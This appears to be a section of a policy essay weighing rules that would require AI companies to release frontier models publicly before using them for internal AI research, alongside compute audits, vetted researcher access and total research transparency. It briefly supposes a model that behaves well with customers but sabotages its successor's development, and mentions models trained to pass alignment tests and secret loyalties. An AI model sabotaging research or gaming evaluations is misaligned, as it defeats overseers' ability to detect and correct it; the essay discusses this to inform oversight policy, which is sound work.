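The fourth step is doubtful because public release and internal research carry different risks. Public release gives a huge number of people access to a model, and some of them are hostile. Internal users are few and mostly want the model to behave well, but the model may have access to training code and be able to do far more damage by itself.

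Suppose a public model gets a million hostile requests a month and its safeguards stop 99.99% of them. It would still give 100 dangerous answers a month, which could be unacceptable if the subject is bioweapons. The same safeguards might be adequate for 500 vetted researchers who never ask about bioweapons. So a model can be too dangerous to release to the public but reasonably safe for a company to use internally.

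A model could be safe for customers and still cause serious problems inside the company that built it. For example, it might refuse every dangerous request from customers but sabotage one in every million changes it makes when working on its successor. The company would not learn about the sabotage from the model's behavior in public use.

The two standards overlap. Customers, like the company's staff, give agents long tasks and access to valuable systems, so in either setting the company needs monitors that catch a model misbehaving on its own initiative. Public use would test those monitors on a much wider variety of work than staff could invent, which is probably the best part of Patel's case.

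AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, restates the argument as the principle that a company should take the lower-stakes risk before the higher-stakes one. This avoids some of the difficulty because neither standard has to contain the other, but public release does have to be the smaller risk. That seems plausible for a model whose main danger is hacking, since the company can withdraw the model and victims can repair their software. It is much less clear for a model that could help somebody start a pandemic, because nobody can recall the instructions once a user has them.

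AdamYedidia largely accepts Patel's proposal but doubts that a trouble-free release would show that a model was safe for building successors. Patel would allow the public version to refuse AI research, which strengthens this doubt because no customer could then discover how the model behaves when it does that work. The chance *r* of anyone noticing would be zero in the earlier formula for the chance of silence, (1 − *r*)^*n*, so silence would be certain even with a hundred million users.

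### Misuse, rivals and weaker versions

One objection is that forced release spreads dangerous abilities. The criminal gang in the hospital example needed 92 days after release to prepare its attack. If the rule led the company to release the model on 1 April instead of 1 June, the gang would be ready on 2 July instead of 1 September. The university group would also make its discovery two months sooner, so hospitals would still have 78 days' warning. But they would have to spend money and staff time on the problem earlier, and some might be less prepared.

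Patel replies that the company can take as long as it needs to build safeguards, provided that it doesn't use the model for research in the meantime. This is reasonable, but it puts pressure on the people who decide when the safeguards are good enough, because the rule delays the company's research until they approve. Many employees already doubt that their companies can safely release the newest models. An outside assessor would probably have to approve the safeguards, or the rule could lead to rushed releases.

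It is harder to keep earlier releases from helping rivals. Chinese companies can distil a released model. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that slowing American companies would slow China too, partly because its companies would have weaker models to copy. Earlier releases would instead speed China up by giving its companies stronger models to copy. Patel would let the public model refuse to do AI research, which would stop a rival from simply asking it to design the rival's next model. But the public model's answers on mathematics and programming could still help a rival train a more capable model.

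A more general reply, from *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), is that the United States could accept some delay because its real advantage over China is about nine times as much AI computing power, not a few months of research. This depends on export controls continuing to work, and on China not pooling its computing power more effectively than the United States does. Brinton adds that secrecy itself makes the race worse, because a company that has to guess how good its rival's best research model is may feel more need to rush than one that can see it.

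The rule would have to apply to every American AI company. Lotz quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is a very substantial delay when frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that adopted Patel's rule would lose more than six weeks with every new model if its competitors did not adopt it too.

A company could also obey the rule but reveal little by releasing a weakened version. Patel's example allows this to some extent, since Fable 5 is a weaker version of Mythos 5. To limit the difference, a regulator could require both versions to use the same weights, so that only the safeguards differed. Alternatively, an assessor could test both versions without their safeguards and require scores within a point or two of each other. Brinton estimated the average gap at Anthropic at about five points, so a looser limit would change very little. The rule would also need to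 define "public", because a model that costs $10,000 a question is technically on sale, but no university group will be able to test it properly.

Small improvements create another loophole. Amodei's waiting period applies to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could start using a slightly better model for research every few weeks and claim that none was a significant advance. Comparing each new model with the last one that completed the wait, instead of with its immediate predecessor, would close most of this loophole.

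### Somebody has to check

An outsider can confirm that a model is on sale, but not that the company is refraining from using a better, unreleased one in its research. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that to check whether a company is delaying internal use, auditors would have to account for all its computing power, in case it was running the restricted model on chips they didn't know about. They would also have to separate internal work from customers' work and make sure that no customer was actually doing AI research for the company.

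That separation is a large job. AdamYedidia quotes a passage in which Patel cites a leaked investor letter. The letter estimates that Anthropic itself accounts for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a database in which a company would log every computing job's chip-hours, type of work, user, model and data. They argue that a company trying hard to cheat could defeat the basic method, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. For a company with a million chips, that is 60,000 chips, which could run many copies of a restricted model. Auditors would still make cheating harder, and the company would need everyone who knew about it to stay silent.

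So a release rule could not replace inspectors inside the company, because it would depend on them. Inspectors would also learn some of what a release leaves hidden. If a company published audited totals of its computing power, outsiders would know what share went to AI research, which would be among the best evidence of use they have had.

### Less drastic options

The table compares what an outsider would see under each proposal and some alternatives, assuming that companies comply.

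| Option | Capability | Use | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period alone | Nothing new | Nothing | Nothing |
| Brinton's rule | Most abilities, from the day research use begins | Which models the company may use for research | Only those involving customers |
| Patel's rule | Most abilities, at least 90 days before research use begins | Which models the company may use for research | Only those involving customers |
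| Age limit on research models | Most abilities, if the company sells the model before it reaches the age limit | How old the research models are | Only those involving customers |
| Access for vetted researchers | Nearly everything they test, if they can publish | Little | Those in their own tests |
| Published test results | Whatever the company tested and reported | Nothing | Nothing, unless a test went wrong and the company reported it |
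| Narrow products | Abilities in one field | Nothing | Only those involving customers |
| Audited computing records | Nothing | Broad shares of computing power | Nothing |
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything | Nearly everything | Nearly everything, if somebody notices |

An age limit on the models used for AI research could achieve much of what Patel wants without tying research to release. Lifland and colleagues suggest letting companies do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. If companies kept selling models within a few months, outsiders would usually have tested each one long before the company could use it for research. In the hospital example, research use would begin on 1 December, more than five months after the university group's discovery. But this works only if the age limit applies to internal use alone. *Comparing AI R&D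 compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes such rules from "uniform" ones, which also restrict external use and would make outsiders wait along with the company.

Vetted access would reveal more about dangerous abilities than a public release, because researchers could test the model with safeguards off, as the British institute did with Mythos 5. Fairly few groups might be enough. If 50 groups each had a 5% chance of noticing and publishing a hazard, the chance that none did would be 0.95^50, or about 8%, compared with 82% for the 20 partners with a 1% chance each in the earlier example.

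These researchers would need the right to publish, and somebody other than the company would have to choose them. Each new group also raises the risk of theft or of unauthorised use like that of Mythos Preview. Still, 50 groups are far easier to vet than the general public, so this looks like the best way to learn what a model can do when it is too dangerous to sell.

Publishing test results without the model is cheaper and safer, but readers have to trust whoever ran the tests. That may be tolerable for capability tests, especially if an assessor repeats some of them. It is a much bigger problem for alignment tests, because a company may have trained its model to do well on them. A company may also redact the results, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence.

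Some people would rather keep the most capable models inside the companies and sell only products built on them. Mills suggests business software, science and mathematics as possible fields. A mathematics product would have let outsiders examine the ability behind the Riemann proof more closely than an announcement does, and it would be of little use to a criminal gang. But hospitals would learn nothing about hacking from it. Outsiders scanning for hazards could even be falsely reassured, because the product would be impressive and harmless.

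These options do little about incidents, but another of Amodei's principles would do more. As Lifland quotes it, companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. The law would also let the government block internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. The duty to disclose incidents would help outside scanners more than the waiting period would, although a company would still have to search its own logs and decide what counts as serious.

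### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* goes much further, describing an arms control agreement in which the United States and China jointly regulate frontier AI so that neither has to fear the other is cutting corners. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, calls research transparency the heart of the plan. Roughly speaking, everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see, such as training code and model designs, and could run any experiment a researcher can run. The weights would stay secure, even from the researchers, and customers' data would stay private.

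Cotra's enthusiasm comes partly from working on METR's study of four companies. Each question needed an obvious connection to the risk of misaligned AI. METR could ask whether a model reasoned in a form other than English (all four companies said no), but not open questions, such as how a company trained its models. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss everything the companies had provided. Once more people could join, they raised points the group had missed.

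With total transparency, outsiders could investigate without knowing in advance what they would find, which is how horizon scanning is supposed to work. Cotra also expects enforcement to become much easier, because researchers at competing companies would have the expertise and the motive to expose a violation. A company would also find it much harder to build a secret loyalty into a model that governments or armies relied on.

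Cotra accepts that the requirement would nearly wipe out the companies' intellectual property and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Without an agreement, American companies would be giving their methods to competitors who might offer nothing in return. The freedom to run experiments also needs limits, which the short description doesn't specify, because fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals even if nobody can copy its weights. Cotra therefore expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, but warns that anything less than full transparency would make it harder to know whether AI systems deserve trust.

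A smaller version might be possible within one country. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies spend a minimum share of their computing power, such as 25%, on safety work whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. Outsiders would see how companies test their models and some of what goes wrong in those tests, but not the research that makes the models more capable.

Openness on either scale would also require people to examine what was released. Anyone could read the agents' messages on DseWiki from the day they appeared, but the public took 103 days to learn what they were. Four companies' complete research records would contain far more material, most of it routine, so outsiders would probably need their own AI models to search it.
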